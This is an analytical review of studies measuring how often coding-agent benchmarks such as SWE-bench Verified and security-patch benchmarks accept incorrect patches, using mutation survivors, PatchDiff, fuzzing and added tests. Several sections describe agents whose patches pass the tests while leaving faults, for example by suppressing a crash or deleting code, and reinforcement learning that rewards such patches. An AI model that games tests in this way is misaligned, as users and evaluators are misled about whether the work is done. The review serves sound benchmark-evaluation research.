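Yu and colleagues compared SWE-ABS's judgments of whether variants are equivalent with human labels. SWE-ABS takes the majority of three judgments on each variant, and the result matched the human label for 98 of 100 randomly sampled variants. That is encouraging, but they don't report how many of the 100 were equivalent, or in which direction the two errors went. If only two were equivalent, answering "different" every time would also have scored 98%. Voting helps most when the judges make unrelated mistakes. Three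 judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, give a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. But SWE-ABS uses GPT-5 by default for every stage, and three judgments from one model would share many of its mistakes.

### From 77% of tasks to 42%

A test that passes on the reference patch and fails on a survivor shows that the two behave differently, so no judge is needed to establish that. PROBE tries to write such tests for its survivors. It then runs each test on rewritten copies of the reference patch, for example with renamed variables or a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop, and discards the test if any copy fails. It also discards tests that a language model flags as too closely tied to the details of the reference patch.

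| | Tasks | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one surviving variant | 385 | 77.0% |
| At least one candidate test | 236 | 47.2% |
| At least one validated test | 211 | 42.2% |

In 42.2% of the tasks, anyone can run a test that gives different results for the reference patch and an accepted variant. This is much stronger evidence than the 77%. The result is fairly stable, since three independent runs of the test generation produced validated tests for 203 to 214 tasks.

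The other 174 tasks may still have survivors that differ from the reference patch. GPT-5-mini may have failed to find an input that reveals the difference, or the difference may not be visible through the public functions, which are all that PROBE's tests can use. The prompt also asks the model whether a difference violates the intended behavior or is a valid alternative, so the model may have noticed some differences and accepted them as valid. When Li and colleagues examined survivors from a random 77 of the 385 tasks, they assigned every task to one of their four kinds of gap and set none aside as harmless. That suggests the true figure is well above 42%, though they were looking for reasons why the tests had missed the survivors, which is a poor way to identify harmless ones. For the variants PROBE made, the share of tasks with a truly different survivor is between 42.2% and 77%.

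Even a confirmed difference from the reference patch is a fault only if someone required the behavior that changed. Users of the astropy file reader had asked for commands and missing-data marks to work regardless of capitalization, so a variant that rejects `No` does not do what they asked. The issue in astropy-13033 was a misleading error message, which the reference patch rewords. A variant with another clear wording would differ from the reference patch every time the error occurs, yet it could satisfy the issue equally well. Among the 209 survivors from PROBE's fixed operators, 14 change a piece of text and 9 raise a different type of error. Determining which of these are faults would require reading the issue and the project's documentation.

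Li and colleagues acknowledge that leftover equivalent variants "would overstate the prevalence of test gaps", but they also write that such variants would mainly make their analysis "more conservative". Only the first statement is right for the 77% figure, since an equivalent survivor can add a task to the count but never remove one. The second is right for the validated tests. No test can pass on the reference patch and fail on an equivalent variant, so equivalent survivors waste PROBE's effort but cannot inflate the 42.2% figure.

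Equivalent variants inflate the 77% only through tasks whose survivors are all equivalent. If a task has five survivors, each with an independent 20% chance of being equivalent, the chance that all five are equivalent is about one in 3,000. But a task with strong tests may have just one survivor, which is more likely than most to be equivalent. It would therefore be useful to know how many tasks have a single survivor.

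### The missing denominator

Calculating a survival rate requires the number of valid variants tried, but Li and colleagues publish only the survivors. The earlier figure of 38% for the language model's variants is therefore a minimum. If PROBE's filters removed 1,000 of the 5,000 variants before the tests ran, the rate is 48%, and if they removed 2,000, it is 64%. The rate for the fixed operators is much less certain. Up to 160,000 attempts left 209 survivors, but in many attempts there was nothing to change, and ten attempts on a function with one comparison can produce the same variant ten times.

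The share of tasks with a survivor doesn't need this denominator, but it rises with the number of variants per task, following 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* if each of *k* variants survives independently with probability *s*. With ten variants per task, an *s* of 13.3% gives 76%, which is what PROBE found with its language model. A very different benchmark would give the same result. Suppose that half of all variants survive in 76% of the tasks, and none survive in the rest:

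| Variants per task | Every task alike, *s* = 13.3% | *s* = 50% in 76% of tasks, 0 in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 38% |
| 2 | 25% | 57% |
| 5 | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 76% | 76% |
| 20 | 94% | 76% |

PROBE's survivors are numerous and concentrated, so its results look more like the right-hand column. With one variant per task instead of ten, the same model and tests would have given a headline figure of roughly 38%. Whether twenty variants per task would have pushed the figure well above 77% depends on the tasks with no survivors so far. Some of those tasks may have very good tests, and others may have tests that accept wrong variants less often.

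Researchers who study mutation testing know both problems. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) compares tools by how often their variants match real faults. It uses a random sample from any tool that made more variants than the reference tool, because more variants give a tool more chances of a match. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study of mutation testing in industry, examines the hypothesis that if one variant of a line survives, most others will too. To the extent that this is true, ten variants of one line are closer to one attempt than to ten.

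### What the tests could accept and what agents submit

SWE-ABS goes further than PROBE, whose language model only reads the tests. The model in SWE-ABS can also run them, see which ones fail and revise the variant until they all pass. This is a sensible way to find gaps in the tests, but the survival rate would mostly measure how persistently the model revises, so it would be a bad estimate of how often incorrect patches pass by accident.

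Agents never see the tests, and Li and colleagues' results show that agents' wrong patches pass much less often. Their validated new tests cover 211 tasks, and each of ten leading agents had between 21 and 45 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. In most of the 211 tasks, the original tests would have accepted a wrong patch, but any given agent either failed those tests or passed the new ones too.

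*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that variants generated by fixed operators resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A variant that a language model writes to look plausible and pass the tests is more like the hand-planted kind, so it may also be unusually hard to catch. However, the real faults in the study all came from one C program of about 6,000 lines, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

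### Whether planted faults stand in for real ones

The coupling effect, proposed in 1978, concerns simple and complicated errors in general. For a benchmark, it matters whether the effect extends to the mistakes that programmers really make. In the main study of this question, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults from five Java programs, each with its fix and the developers' tests. Their material looks much like SWE-bench, with exactly one of the developers' tests exposing the fault in 80% of cases.

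For each real fault, one study built two test suites that were identical except for one test, so that one suite caught the fault and the other missed it. The study then ran both suites on variants of the fixed program. It counted a fault as coupled to the variants if the suite that caught the fault also detected at least one more variant than the other suite. By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled.

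Some of that comes from coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests run. A test that reaches new code will kill some variants there whether or not it is a good test. Adding a test that reached new code increased the number of variants the suite killed in 94% of cases, compared with 59% when the added test ran only code that the other tests already ran. Tests of the second kind killed two additional variants on average.

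For 32 of the 95 faults with no coupled variant, a stronger or new operator would have helped, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type. Just and colleagues could find no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, the developers had to rewrite or modify an algorithm. One fault, a numerical error, was the check `u * v == 0`, meant to test whether either number is zero. For large integers, the product can overflow to zero when neither number is zero. No small standard change to the corrected line, `(u == 0) || (v == 0)`, reproduces that mistake.

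So a test suite can miss a real fault even when no variant survives, at least with fixed operators. This is another reason not to treat the 115 tasks with no surviving variant as proven safe.

The reverse inference, that a real fault would pass the tests because a variant did, is even weaker. Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that those with higher mutation scores tended to catch more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this comparison ignores the size of the test suite. A larger suite kills more variants and catches more faults, so the two will rise together even if they are otherwise barely related. When they compared suites of equal size, in C and Java programs, the correlation became weak. They also found that fewer than 1% of the variants behaved like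 the real faults.

Yet among suites of equal size, those with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than randomly chosen ones. Papadakis and colleagues conclude that variants are good guides to improving tests, even though the score is a poor predictor of how many faults the tests will catch. Similarly, PROBE's surviving variants show where to add tests but are a poor estimate of how many wrong patches the benchmark accepts. All three studies predate variants written by a language model that can see the tests, and the link between those variants and real faults may be weaker or stronger.

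### A benchmark that reports both sides

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It measures how well coding agents can write a complete test suite from a detailed description of what a program should do. The benchmark has 165 open-source programs, with an average of 74 wrong variants each, and every variant breaks one requirement in the description.

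For each agent, Egashira's group reports the mutation score of the agent's tests and a validity rate, which is the share of those tests that pass on the reference program. An agent could get a perfect validity rate with a single test that always passes, even though it kills no variants, or a perfect mutation score with one that always fails. The group therefore excludes any test that fails on the reference program before computing the mutation score.

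| Agent's model | Mutation score | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% |

Almost all of Claude Opus 5's tests are valid, but together they miss nearly half of the variants. Someone who saw only the validity rate would wrongly think the program was well tested.

Egashira and colleagues keep a variant only if the reference tests kill it, so the mutation score has a known denominator. Every variant behaves differently from the reference program, and a score of 100% is possible. The description also makes clear whether the behavior was required. But this method cannot reveal gaps in the reference tests, because it discards the variants that survive them, which are the ones PROBE looks for. The variants are also deliberately hard to catch, and for 73% of them, only one reference test does so. The 44.5% of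 variants that Claude Opus 5's tests miss is therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary bugs they would miss.

### What a survival study should report

A study of a benchmark's own tests can't require those tests to kill every variant, so it has to account for the uncertain variants. The table lists the figures a reader needs and what Li and colleagues provide.

| Figure | PROBE on SWE-bench Verified |
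|---|---|
| Attempts per task, and whether the generator saw the tests | 10 by a model that saw them; up to 320 by fixed operators |
| Distinct valid variants that ran against the tests | not reported |
| Surviving variants | 1,915 from the model, 209 from the operators |
| Survivors that a validated test tells apart from the reference patch | at least one in 211 tasks; number of variants not reported |
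| Errors of the equivalence screen, in each direction | not reported |
| Survivors that violate required behavior, in a human's judgment | no separate count; 77 sampled tasks sorted by type of gap |

A study should also give the share of tasks with a survivor for one, two, five and ten variants per task, so that readers can compare its results with those of studies that made a different number of attempts. This would need no new experiments for PROBE if the logs record which attempt produced each survivor, and Li and colleagues have published their data and code.

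## Searching for counterexamples to patches that passed

A surviving variant shows that a benchmark's tests could accept an incorrect patch. To find out how often they did, researchers take patches that agents submitted and the tests accepted, and search for counterexamples, which are inputs on which a patch behaves incorrectly. Because agents wrote these patches, any errors found are ones that agents actually make. But if the search finds no counterexample, the patch may be correct or the search may have been too weak.

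Wang and colleagues searched for counterexamples to patches that passed SWE-bench Verified in a study they presented at ICSE 2026, a software-engineering conference. They collected all 877 passing patches from CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, which were then among the strongest agents.

### Test files that the benchmark never runs

The easiest search uses tests that already exist. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, but a patch can break behavior tested in other files. Wang and colleagues ran every test file in the project on each agent's patch and on the reference patch, and looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. They repeated those tests 20 times on the reference patch to remove flaky ones, which pass or fail at random. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as checks for trailing spaces.

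| Agent | Passing patches | Patches that fail another developer test | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, and the resolve rates fell by 4.5 points on average. One of the 68 is CodeStory's patch for django-13279, an issue about writing login sessions in Django's older format when a certain setting is on. It failed a test in a file that the benchmark doesn't run, apparently because Django's own function for reading the old format could not read what the patch had written.

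These failures are hard to dispute, since the project's developers wrote the tests and the reference patch passes them. But the tests in the unchanged files predate the fix, so they can show that a patch broke something, but not that it solved only part of the issue.

### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

To go beyond the existing tests, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It tries to write a new test that passes with one of the two patches, the agent's or the reference, and fails with the other. It works in six steps:

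1. **Compare the patches.** If they are identical apart from comments, PatchDiff stops.
2. **Choose functions to test.** PatchDiff runs the project's tests on both versions and records each chain of calls that leads from a test to a function that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that is not itself part of a test becomes a target. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably care how it behaves. If there are more than ten targets, PatchDiff keeps the ten with the shortest chains.
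3. **Gather the code.** It cuts the relevant files down to the functions in those chains and marks the lines where existing tests call the target.
4. **Generate tests.** For each target, a language model gets both patches, the code and one example chain from each version. Its instructions are to work out how the patches differ and then write a test file that separates them. PatchDiff requests ten answers per target.
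5. **Repair the tests.** If a file does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model sees the results from the reference patch and corrects the tests. PatchDiff allows two rounds of this.
6. **Filter the tests.** PatchDiff discards tests that enter the project's code through some function other than the target. It then runs each remaining test 20 times per patch and keeps it if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

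Even if the two patches behave identically, a test that fails at random about 3% of the time has an even chance of getting through the filter. This is probably rare, since Wang and colleagues report no such case among the differences they later examined by hand.

This works well only if the model sees both patches. On 133 of the patches, Wang and colleagues also tried Pynguin and CoverUp, two general test generators that try to cover as much code as possible. PatchDiff found differences in behavior between 56 of those patches and their reference patches. The other tools found none, partly because they often failed to run on these projects.

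PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of all 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed all of the developers' tests. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests even though PatchDiff found no difference for them.

The 29.6% depends on how thoroughly PatchDiff searched, just as the share of tasks with a surviving variant depends on the number of variants. PatchDiff used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to write at most 100 test files per patch before repairs. A current model would probably find differences in many more patches. Two programmers rarely write code that behaves the same on every input, so a strong enough search might find differences between most patches and their references, even when the patches are correct.

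### A worked example: sympy-22714

In the algebra library SymPy, `Point2D(1, 2)` is the point in the plane with coordinates 1 and 2. Coordinates must be real numbers, so SymPy computes the imaginary part of each one with the function `im` and raises an error if the result is not zero.

SymPy also lets users switch off automatic simplification with `evaluate(False)`. In that mode, `im(1)` doesn't become 0 but remains the unsimplified expression `im(1)`. Python treats 0 as false and an expression like this as true, so the check raised an error about imaginary coordinates for perfectly ordinary points. A user reported this as a bug. Simplified to a single coordinate `x`, the old check and the two patches look like this:

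```python
# Old code
if im(x):
    raise ValueError

# Reference patch
if im(x).is_zero is False:
    raise ValueError

# CodeStory's patch
if evaluate and im(x):
    raise ValueError
```

The reference patch raises the error only if SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory's patch skips the whole check when simplification is off. Both patches prevent the error described in the bug report, so both pass the benchmark's tests.

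PatchDiff produced a test that creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is SymPy's name for the square root of −1.

| Input | Old code | Reference patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Point2D(1, 2)` with simplification off | error | creates the point | creates the point |
| `Point2D(I, 1)` with simplification off | error | error | creates the point |

The first row shows the bug, which both patches fix. In the second row, the old code correctly raised an error, but CodeStory's patch creates a point that shouldn't exist. Wang and colleagues judged the patch incorrect because it breaks a check that worked before.

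Without the test, a reviewer would have to know how `im` behaves in both modes to see what is wrong with the patch. The test would also catch any later patch with the same fault.

### Why the patches behaved differently

Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 77 of the 260 patches and compared each with its reference patch by hand. They broke both patches into individual changes in behavior, matched the changes that served the same purpose, and determined which change caused the difference PatchDiff had found.

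| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches make the same change, but in different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
| The agent's patch makes an extra change | 21 (27.3%) |
| The patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| The agent's patch lacks a change | 4 (5.2%) |

The agents' patches did too much about five times as often as they did too little. In 13 of the 21 patches with an extra change, the agent had added code, such as a special case or another safety check, to handle more situations. That can make a program more robust, but it can also introduce bugs. Of the 22 patches in the sample that were certainly incorrect, 8 were incorrect because of a faulty extra change.

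In sympy-23262, Learn-by-interact's patch and the reference patch make the same change in different ways, and the reference patch seems to be the worse one. The function they change writes a tuple, a fixed list of values, as Python code. The old code left out the comma that a single-item tuple needs at the end, as in `(1,)`. Learn-by-interact's patch adds the comma only when there is one item, but the reference patch adds it to every tuple, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. Treating every difference from the reference as an error would count this one against the agent.

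### From 22 patches to 11%

One member of the team then judged whether each of the 77 patches was correct, and discussed unclear cases with a second member. They found 22 patches certainly incorrect (28.6%) and 4 certainly correct (5.2%). They could not tell whether the other 51 (66.2%) were correct.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches broke something unrelated to the issue, as in sympy-22714. Six solved only part of the issue. In scikit-learn-14496, for example, a setting should accept fractions between 0 and 1, but some still cause an error with the agent's patch. Three patches included a harmful change unrelated to the fix, and two contained plain programming errors. One of these, for sympy-20801, tries to catch a type of error whose name the file never defines. Python looks up the name only when an error occurs, and no test triggered one.

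The 51 uncertain patches mostly differ from the reference in details that the issue does not mention. In matplotlib-25311, a user could not save a figure to a file because its canvas can't be saved. The reference patch leaves the canvas out of the file but keeps it available after loading, whereas CodeStory's patch sets it to nothing. CodeStory's approach is common practice for such problems, and nobody had said whether the canvas must still be available after loading.

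To estimate the share of all passing patches that are incorrect, Wang and colleagues assumed that the 260 patches contain incorrect ones at the same rate as the sample. They then added the 23 patches that failed a developer test but for which PatchDiff had found no difference:

*(260 × 22/77 + 23) ÷ 877 = 97.3 ÷ 877 ≈ 11.1%*

The paper gives 11.0%, presumably because of rounding. The resulting inflation of the resolve rate is 6.2 points in the abstract and 6.4 in the main text. Multiplying 11.0% by the average resolve rate of 58.5% gives 6.4 points, so 6.4 is probably the intended figure.

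The formula doesn't account for the 45 of the 260 patches that were already known to fail a developer test. If we count all 68 such failures directly and extrapolate only to the other 215 patches, where 11 of the 66 sampled were incorrect, we get 11.8%. This is well within the sampling error of about three points either way.

The uncertain patches matter much more, because the 11% treats all 51 of them as correct.

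| Share of uncertain patches that are really incorrect | Share of all passing patches that are incorrect |
|---|---|
| none | 11% |
| half | 21% |
| all | 31% |

These figures don't include wrong patches that both PatchDiff and the developers' tests missed, so the 11% is best read as a conservative minimum for these three agents. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, reports the counts, including the 51 uncertain cases, without the extrapolation.

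The 29.6% is the share of passing patches for which PatchDiff found *different* behavior. It is easily misquoted as the share that are incorrect, which would nearly triple the paper's own estimate. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports it correctly, but when the number appears in a summary, it is worth checking which share is meant.

### Requiring a counterexample for every verdict

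A more recent study, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses much stronger models to judge the patches and accepts their verdicts only if running a program confirms them. It examines SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks built like SWE-bench but meant for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely in future. On these tasks, a patch earns the reward if it passes the tests, so every false acceptance rewards the model for an incorrect patch.

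Zhang and colleagues first removed or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, and chose 512 of the remaining tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempted each task eight times and produced 1,854 distinct passing patches. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately labeled each patch as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Both models saw the issue, the relevant code and the patch, but not the reference patch or the tests.

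A judge model that labeled a patch incorrect also had to write a script to demonstrate the fault. Zhang and colleagues ran each script on the old code, the reference patch and the patch being judged. They counted a false acceptance only if both judges had labeled the patch incorrect and a script gave the same output for the old code and the reference patch but a different output for the judged patch.

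In the `page_count` example, 20 items would be a valid counterexample, because only the agent's patch changes the old result. With 21 items, the old code returns 2 and the reference patch returns 3, so no script using that input could count as a counterexample, even against a patch that still returned 2.

The rule therefore finds damage to existing behavior and misses incomplete fixes, but it avoids most of the doubt that left Wang and colleagues with 51 uncertain patches. If the developer's fix didn't change some behavior, there is good reason to think that other fixes shouldn't change it either, while the details of new behavior are much more open to interpretation.

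| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say incorrect, and a counterexample confirms it | 484 | 26.1% |
| Both say incorrect, but no counterexample confirms it | 172 | 9.3% |
| The judges disagree, or at least one is uncertain | about 520 | 28.0% |
| Both say correct | about 680 | 36.6% |

The middle two rows make up the 37.3% of patches that Zhang and colleagues call undetermined. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 have at least one confirmed case. In a task from the data library pandas, for instance, a patch passed every test but ignored an option called `into=`.

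The judges' labels would have been a poor measure without the scripts, because the share of patches labeled incorrect depended heavily on the model. Claude labeled 705 patches incorrect (38%) and GPT labeled 1,088 (59%), and Cohen's kappa between them was only 0.50.

A counterexample may not settle whether a patch is incorrect. Two members of the team judged 15 of the confirmed false acceptances by hand, without seeing the models' verdicts. One found 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. If those proportions held for all 484, the confirmed share would fall from 26% to between 17% and 21%. But the reviewers saw only the patch, not the counterexample, and may have overlooked faults that the scripts had exposed. Fifteen patches are too few to tell whether the disagreement comes more from mistaken confirmations or from faults the reviewers missed.

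The 26% is more than twice Wang and colleagues' estimate, but they don't contradict each other. Qwen3.5-9B is much weaker than the best agents, the tasks are different, and the judges were far better at finding faults than GPT-4o-mini.

### What stricter tests did to the trained models

Zhang and colleagues turned the counterexamples into new tests and measured whether models trained with them wrote better patches. They kept a test only if it accepted the old code, the reference patch and every passing patch that had not been confirmed as wrong, and then removed more tests after checking them against patches from training. This left 493 tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. Another 81 tasks had confirmed false acceptances but got no new tests, most often because every passing patch from the model was wrong, which left no independent correct patch to show that a new test was fair.

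They then trained Qwen3.5-9B three times with the new tests and three times without them. On the 143 tasks, the models trained with the new tests earned rewards about 13 percentage points less often. To see whether the models had changed or only the grading had, Zhang and colleagues used the new tests to regrade patches from two of the runs without them. The share of patches that earned a reward fell by 13.2 points in one run and 14.5 in the other. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from stricter grading. The models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the models from those two runs would have.

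| Training | Resolve rate on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Resolve rate on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| without the new tests | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| with the new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The difference on Pro is too small to mean much, since the three runs with the new tests ranged from 54.9% to 61.6%. These benchmarks also can't reliably measure the improvement that matters most here, writing fewer wrong patches, because their ordinary tests accept wrong patches too.

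In a sample of passing patches from the training runs, the new tests caught only a quarter of the false acceptances, and about half were on tasks with no new tests. Most wrong patches that had earned a reward before still earned one, so the runs don't show that false acceptances are harmless in training. Zhang and colleagues also mention Arctic-SWE, a study from about the same time that did find a benefit from stronger tests. It used 4,889 tasks with loose tests, but trained only one model per condition.

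### Security patches that stop the crash and leave the flaw

The same problem is often worse when agents repair security flaws, because many of these benchmarks start with a single input. A flaw report usually includes a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. The benchmark gives the agent the report, applies the agent's patch and reruns the input. The patch passes if the program no longer crashes.

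Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that blocking a working attack does not prove that the flaw it demonstrated is gone. The patch may leave other ways to exploit the flaw, or it may disable the feature altogether.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much the crash check misses. They collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, and had three Claude models of increasing ability attempt every bug. For each patch, they built the program, ran the proof of concept ten times, ran the project's existing tests, and then ran the tests the developers had added with their own fix.

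| Model | Crash stops | Passes the developers' new tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 seems to have almost solved the task when judged by the crash check alone, but a third of the patches that pass this check fail the developers' tests. Also requiring patches to pass the projects' existing tests makes little difference, since about 95% of the model's patches do.

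One of the bugs is in PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of evenly spaced values. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashes because PHP treats a non-text value as text. A defensive patch could raise an error whenever the function is about to do this. That stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting `'0'` to a number. The developers' new test includes this call.

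The 32.7% is not comparable to the error rates for SWE-bench, because SWE-bench already grades patches with the same kind of test as the developers' new tests in this study. The figure measures how many more patches would pass without those tests. Some patches that pass them may still be wrong, and some that fail may be valid fixes.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and searched for new counterexamples. Their benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't find the fix just by looking where the program crashed. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a model would be less able to reproduce a fix from its training data.

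A flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, shows why the location matters. mruby has a compiler, which translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine, which carries them out. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list, which the virtual machine then reads. Because of a wrong constant, the compiler sometimes passed 15 arguments without packing them. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read the wrong part of memory.

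The developers corrected the compiler. An agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value is a list. This stops the reported crash, but similar code elsewhere in the virtual machine has no such check and can still crash. The agent's patch also fails if the first argument is a list, because the check succeeds and the program silently continues with the wrong arguments.

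To catch patches like this, Shen and colleagues used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. For each task, they fuzzed the flawed program for ten minutes with inputs derived from the proof of concept and for another ten minutes more broadly. They sorted the results into two groups:

- inputs that crash the flawed program but not the program with the reference patch;
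- harmless inputs, which cause no memory error in either.

A patch had to prevent a crash on every input in the crashing group. On the harmless inputs, it had to cause no new memory errors and produce the same results as the reference patch. It also had to pass all of the project's own tests that the reference patch passes.

| Requirement | Average of 11 agents | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
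| Stops the original crash | 83.1% | 97.2% |
| Also stops the related crashes | 65.9% | 81.7% |
| Also meets the requirements for normal behavior | 45.3% | 59.2% |

About a fifth of the patches that stopped the original crash failed on a related input. These failures are unusually clear evidence, because a memory error is a fault however the issue is worded. Another quarter failed only the checks on normal behavior. Relying on the crash check alone overstated the agents' success by a factor of 1.83. That factor would probably be lower for ordinary security bugs, since Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that are easy to suppress in the wrong place.

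Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. In 41 of them, it added a narrow safeguard near the point of the crash. Other agents sometimes removed the code that crashed. In nDPI, a program that analyzes network traffic, an agent called Buttercup deleted the entire section that extracts information about encrypted connections.

Like PatchDiff, the comparison of results on harmless inputs treats the reference patch as the standard, which could cause many false alarms. Shen and colleagues examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that every one had left the flaw unfixed. PatchDiff's differences were far more ambiguous, with only 22 of 77 patches certainly incorrect. One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues had checked each reference patch by hand and removed changes unrelated to the flaw. They also compared the output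 of the whole program, whereas PatchDiff can test a single function with arguments that no user would supply.

Shen and colleagues reviewed the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% still left part of the flaw in place. Those patches changed the program in ways that none of the generated inputs had exercised.

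## Adding tests and re-scoring the agents

Once someone finds an input that exposes a wrong patch, the benchmark's maintainers can add it to the tests that every later patch must pass. EvalPlus, released by Liu, Xia and colleagues in 2023, did this for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short exercises that each ask a model to write a single Python function. It makes new inputs by altering existing ones according to their type, for instance by removing or repeating an item in a list, and checks whether the model's function gives the same results as a reference solution. Yu and colleagues report that the exercises ended up with 80 times more tests, and Li and colleagues report that pass rates fell by 15–20%.

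In SWE-bench, a test often has to set up a database or draw a figure before it can check anything, so altering lists at random won't produce many useful tests. UTBoost, SWE-ABS and PROBE instead use a language model to write the tests.

### UTBoost: tests from the issue and the code

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, described the earliest of these methods. (Boxi Yu was also the first author of the later SWE-ABS paper.) UTBoost works in four steps:

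1. **Find the right place.** GPT-4o sees the issue, the pull request's tests and a tree of the project's files, and names three files where new tests might belong. It then sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, chooses the relevant ones, and finally chooses the lines.
2. **Write the tests.** The model gets those lines with ten lines of context on either side and writes new tests. UTBoost asks 61 times per task, 60 of them with settings that make the answers more varied.
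3. **Compare the patches.** UTBoost runs the new tests on the reference patch and on every agent's passing patch. If the results differ, it flags the task.
4. **Review.** Two of the researchers look at each flagged task and decide whether the original tests were too weak. If so, the new tests join the test suite.

The model writes its tests without seeing the reference patch, which UTBoost uses only in the third step. That step also needs at least one passing patch from an agent, so UTBoost could not cover the 18% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified that no agent had solved at the time.

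One of the flagged tasks is seaborn-3010, about a function in a plotting library that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. It should cope with missing values. The pull request's test has *x* and *y* missing together, while UTBoost's new test has only *x* missing. A patch from an IBM agent drops the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then have different lengths. Suppose the data are *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and *y* = 2, 4, 6, 8, 10:

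| Missing values | *x* after the agent's patch | *y* after the agent's patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* in row 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6, 8, 10 | correct curve |
| only *x* in row 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | error |
| *x* in row 2, *y* in row 3 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | wrong curve, no error |

The original test covers the first row, and UTBoost's test covers the second. The third row is an extra case that follows from the same code. It is the worst of the three because the patch pairs 3 with 4 and fits a curve to points that aren't in the data.

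Yu, Zhu and colleagues applied UTBoost to Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They found 36 tasks whose tests were too weak, of which 23 are in Lite, 26 are in Verified and 13 are in both. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%).

These percentages cover only the tasks where UTBoost had already found a problem. Judging by their scores, the 44 agents on Lite produced about 3,450 passing patches in total, so the new tests rejected roughly 5%.

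### Wrong patches that needed no new test

UTBoost reports 345 wrongly accepted patches, but many of them passed because of a different fault, in how SWE-bench reads test results. SWE-bench searches the printed log of a test run for test names and words such as "ok". In the log for django-13710, a test's name is on one line and its description is on the next, followed by "ok". The script that reads the log mistook the description, "Regression for #9362", for the name. In django-15278, it misread 55 of the pass-to-pass tests. If the script can't match a failure to the right test, that failure may never count against the patch.

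Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote a better script, which stores earlier lines and searches back through them for anything that looks like a test name. It changed the lists of tests for 164 of the 300 tasks in Lite and 271 of the 500 in Verified.

| Wrongly accepted patches | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Rejected after correcting the log reading | 64 | 79 |
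| Rejected by either | 176 | 169 |
| Rejected only by correcting the log reading | 6 | 77 |

The last row follows from the other three. In Verified, nearly half of the 169 patches failed tests that the benchmark already had, so the 345 is a poor measure of how weak those tests were. The 262 patches that the new tests rejected are a better measure.

### SWE-ABS: coverage first, then wrong patches

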